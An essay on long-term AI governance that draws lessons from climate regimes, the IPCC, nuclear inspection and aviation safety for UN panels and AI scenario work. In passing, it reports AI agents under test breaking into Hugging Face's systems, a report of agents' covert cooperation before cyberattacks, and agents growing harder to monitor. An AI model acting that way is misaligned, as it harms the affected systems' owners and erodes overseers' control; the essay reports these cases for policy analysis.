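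Even people who take this possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published in November, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his middle estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. A government that accepted Erdil's numbers would need both an emergency plan for the one-in-five case and rules that could last through several elections, a recession and the departure of everyone who had drafted them.

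The exercises give little help with the second task, because they mostly treat governance as a state of the world. A scenario gets a score for cooperation, or a respondent moves a slider, but neither explains how an institution changes. An inspectorate founded in 2028 might lose its best engineers to the companies it inspects, or keep testing for the dangers of 2028 after the main dangers have changed. Its budget might shrink after ten quiet years, perhaps because it had prevented the accidents that would have justified the money. These problems have affected regulators in many other fields, so people can foresee them without knowing what AI will be able to do in 2045.

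Short scenarios can still identify early choices that would be hard to undo. In Open Frontier, much of the world comes to depend on Chinese AI systems by 2030, and in Transformation Economy, Britain depends more on American ones. A country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on one foreign supplier will find it expensive to switch in 2040, however AI has developed by then. The Government Office for Science could extend its scenarios with little extra work by starting from each 2030 world and asking which arrangements a government elected in 2040 could still reverse.

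Who takes part also affects which of these choices get attention. Of the 232 CFR respondents who gave their location, 84 per cent were in North America, and fewer than 1 per cent, or at most two people, were in each of sub-Saharan Africa, South and South-East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America. Yet the survey asked how poorer countries could benefit from AI, and CFR reported that 64 per cent thought this would require a fundamental change in how companies build it. Officials in Kenya or Indonesia might have put the price of electricity first, but that was not one of the answers on the questionnaire.

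The CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, which is a sensible way to find people who know about foreign policy but reaches few of those who will live under the results. About 41 per cent of those who gave their age were 65 or older, and only two or three people were under 35.

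## What climate governance can teach about governing AI over decades

Most scenarios and surveys about AI treat governance as a fixed condition of some future year. Climate policy shows how one international regime has changed over more than thirty years. One case cannot establish how such regimes usually develop, but this one shows some ways they can surprise the people who design them.

### From Rio to 2026

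Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, less than two years after the first IPCC report. They moved quickly partly because the convention required little of them. They agreed to aim to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, report their emissions and keep meeting, but they accepted no binding limits on emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added limits for rich countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions over 2008–12. Its negotiators modelled it on the ozone treaties, in which a vague convention of 1985 led within three years to binding cuts that governments later tightened. But a handful of companies made most of the gases that destroy ozone and could soon sell substitutes, whereas the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. The United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada left, and China had no target. Most of the remaining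 countries with targets met them, but world emissions kept rising.

After governments failed to agree on a broader binding treaty in Copenhagen in 2009, they gave up negotiating each other's targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years, but is not legally required to achieve it. Nearly every country joined on these terms. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, when President Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from the 1992 convention and the IPCC.

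Fossil carbon dioxide emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* concludes that the world can no longer meet the Paris target of 1.5 °C without temporarily exceeding it. The climate regime has therefore failed by its own standard, although new technology and climate policy have reduced the warming the world is heading for.

After 1992, governments accepted weaker climate obligations to get more countries to join. A forecaster that year who knew how the ozone treaties had developed would probably have expected binding limits to spread and tighten. The routine work of emissions inventories, expert reviews and annual meetings grew much more steadily than the obligations did.

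At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Political interest is high. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. The climate convention took about fifteen months to negotiate, so a year is ambitious but possible for a text that leaves the hard obligations until later. Independent oversight is a much bigger request, since even under the Paris Agreement governments still report their own emissions and outside experts only review the reports.

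### Many institutions, none in charge

In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that the UN treaties were only part of climate governance. They described a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of institutions that each govern part of the same problem, with none in charge of the others. The one for climate included the UN talks, the ozone treaty, development banks, clubs of large economies and deals between pairs of countries. Keohane and Victor thought it had arisen because governments wanted different things and were unsure what a single comprehensive treaty would cost them.

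Dividing climate governance among several institutions lets governments make progress on one part of the problem while they are stuck on another, and change one institution without reopening the others. In 2016, for example, governments used the ozone treaty to restrict hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases that do not harm ozone. By some estimates, this will avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. The drawback is that countries can choose the institution with the weakest requirements, and some problems may be no institution's responsibility.

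AI governance already looks like this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, found more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which had been tested for their real-world effects. It also listed AI summits, standards bodies, the OECD, a network of government safety institutes and an industry forum, and called each "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

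Matthijs Maas, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, applied regime theory to AI in his 2021 doctoral thesis. He asked why a regime for AI might arise, how its parts would connect, how it would change, whether overlaps between its parts would help or harm, and what governments could do to improve it. He gave particular attention to change, because AI may alter the work of the institutions that govern it. In 2020, Maas, Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp compared a central AI organisation with a fragmented system. A central body would have more authority and make it harder to shop around for lenient rules, but it could be slow and brittle. They warned that locking in a badly designed central body might be worse than fragmentation.

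The best answer probably depends on the risk. One country can do some good by requiring labels on AI-generated images, whatever other countries decide. A limit on training the most powerful systems works much less well if some countries don't join, because a developer may be able to move its work to one of them.

### Building an IPCC for AI

In 2018, France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States was reluctant, and by 2020 the proposal had become the Global Partnership on AI, which focused on practical projects and later merged with the OECD's work. In October 2023, a group of technologists, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, again called for an independent panel. The following year, researchers brought together by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University doubted that one body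 could be fast, expert and acceptable to every government. They suggested a UN process alongside a narrower scientific report on advanced AI, and roughly that arrangement now exists.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members but do not approve findings |
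| Main reports | Every six or seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on urgent matters |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, except military uses |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. More than 100 experts contributed to the report's second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its advisers came from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, was not among the 29 countries. Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage from this edition, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

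The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese. In its preliminary report in July, the panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence about AI may get it too late to act. This resembles Collingridge's control dilemma. The panel also admitted that it had little evidence about which governance measures work.

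The panel released its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but held that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel produced the brief in about two months, which is very fast by the IPCC's standards, and released it before editing was complete.

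Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examines the panel's weaknesses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. The founding resolution does not say how the panel should set its procedures, because governments could not agree on them. The panel's thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Oweke sees a trade-off in the panel's distance from governments. Governments approve IPCC findings line by line, which slows the work and has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it later. No government is tied to the AI panel's findings in this way, least of all the United States, which voted against the panel's appointment.

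In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. He acknowledges that the panel wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. His objection still deserves attention because lawmakers often copy definitions from international bodies without the rest of the report.

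### A common set of scenarios

Besides an assessment panel, climate researchers share a few emission pathways, which thousands of studies use. A government can therefore combine one team's estimate of flooding with another's estimate of crop losses. Governments can rarely combine studies of AI this way. If one team assumes that AI does a fifth of office work in 2035 and another assumes half, a finance minister cannot combine the first team's forecast of tax revenue with the second's forecast of spending on unemployment benefits.

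Existing sets of AI scenarios measure different things. The British government grades AI in its scenarios by the share of mental tasks at which it matches people. The Centre for Future Generations asks whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. It counts an international safety agreement only if at least 20 countries or regions take part, including the United States, the EU and China. Shared definitions would let researchers compare sets of scenarios and let critics concentrate on testing a few models thoroughly. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models receive.

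The case against shared scenarios begins with RCP8.5, a climate scenario that many researchers mistook for the expected future. When everyone uses the same scenarios, everyone shares their mistakes. Suppose five teams each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking the development that turns out to matter most. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵) if they work independently, but 20 per cent if they all use the same set of scenarios. The difference would be smaller in practice because real teams read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues also think decision-makers need structured disagreement more than consensus.

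A shared set of AI scenarios might also be out of date before anyone had used it. Climate researchers held their first workshop on the new climate scenarios in June 2023, published the final design in April 2026 and expect an IPCC report to use the scenarios in 2028 or 2029. The British government drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in full in April 2025 and replaced them fourteen months later. If a shared AI set were replaced as quickly, researchers who took two years to build studies on it would finish after its replacement had appeared.

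A modest version seems worth trying. Researchers could agree on definitions and a few numbers, such as the cost of computing power and the share of tasks AI can do, while separate teams write the scenario narratives. Each release would carry an expiry date. Bengio and colleagues have started with OECD scenarios, in which progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. These scenarios are broad enough to last, but a ministry would need much more detail to test a policy.

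### How far the analogy goes

Climate negotiators can use a simple physical relationship between emissions and warming. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds roughly 0.45 °C, so a temperature limit implies an emissions budget that countries can argue over. A tonne emitted in 2050 will cause about as much warming as a tonne emitted today. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, but the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. If that continued for five years, developers could match a system trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, using 3⁵ = 243 times fewer, or about 4 × 10²². A fixed limit on computing power would therefore restrict what AI can do less each year. Better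 models of AI would not guarantee a treaty, since good physics has not been enough to settle climate politics.

Everyone who drives a car or heats a house with gas contributes to climate change, whereas AI development involves far fewer actors. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. This small number makes AI more like the ozone problem, and one agreement between the two governments could cover most of the capacity. Either government could also wreck the agreement, as the United States weakened Kyoto by staying out. The number of actors may also grow, since companies that publish their models let many others adapt them.

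**Secrecy.** Any country with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and the IPCC reviews published research, but much of the important evidence about AI is inside companies. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its owners are training there. Governments do not have equal access either. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for assessments. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House then kept its framework for evaluating such models private. There may be good security reasons for this, but a UN panel that relies on public evidence will often know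 less than American officials, who can ignore its advice.

AI treaties would need much more frequent reviews than climate treaties because AI can advance much faster than emissions grow. Since 1990, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry have grown by an average of about 1.5 per cent a year, or nearly 8 per cent over the five years between Paris pledges. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. Governments would also need to give somebody the power to change technical rules between reviews, since legislation can take years (the EU took more than three to pass its AI Act).

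The people who will suffer most from climate change are mostly not those who gain from burning fossil fuels, and many are poor or not yet born. Some harms from AI also fall mainly on people with little influence over it, such as speakers of languages that AI systems handle badly. But a catastrophic loss of control over AI would endanger its developers and their governments too. That gives them a stronger selfish reason to cooperate than large emitters have had, if they believe the danger is real and do not think falling behind a rival would be worse.

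### Nuclear inspectors and air-crash investigators

People who see advanced AI mainly as a security threat often prefer nuclear precedents. In 2023 Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the members of the UN Security Council that they faced "an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI agents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

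Nuclear inspectors track plutonium by weight, treating 8 kilograms as roughly the amount a country would need to make a bomb. Inspectors could also count advanced chips, since few factories make them, but a thief can copy a finished AI model, which is impossible with plutonium. The nuclear regime also lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to its other members, a division that would be hard to defend for a technology that hospitals and schools use. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the November summit that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for countries that cannot afford their own.

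In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation modelled on the UN's aviation agency, which audits countries' safety oversight. The organisation would certify whether countries enforce minimum standards, and members could refuse to trade in AI products, or in the chips needed to make them, with countries it did not certify. This would give countries a reason to join, which the climate regime has mostly lacked.

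Aviation investigators also publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can correct the same fault. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Guterres drew on the same idea of learning from mistakes when he called for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses. The UN panel considers incident reporting and independent scrutiny useful starting points, but warns that they may not be enough as AI agents become harder to monitor. Airlines could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the world intact and able to investigate.

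Governments can draw on more than one precedent. The IPCC is a useful model for gathering evidence but a poor one for stopping a dangerous training run. Governments could start an incident-reporting system soon, without waiting for agreement on inspections or a broader treaty.

### What climate researchers could borrow

Climate governance can also learn from AI governance. The International AI Safety Report (2025) introduced short "Key Updates" because its writers thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, and published two within six weeks that autumn. The 2026 edition also used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute alongside its scenarios, whereas climate scenarios still come without probabilities.

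Climate scientists could issue a short official update whenever the price of clean energy or a major country's policy changed enough to make a scenario misleading. Such updates would have to get lighter review, and a hasty correction could also do harm. An engineer designing a sea wall to last a century can wait for a thorough assessment of the ice sheets, but a researcher choosing an emission pathway this year should not have to rely on one that starts from 2015 data.
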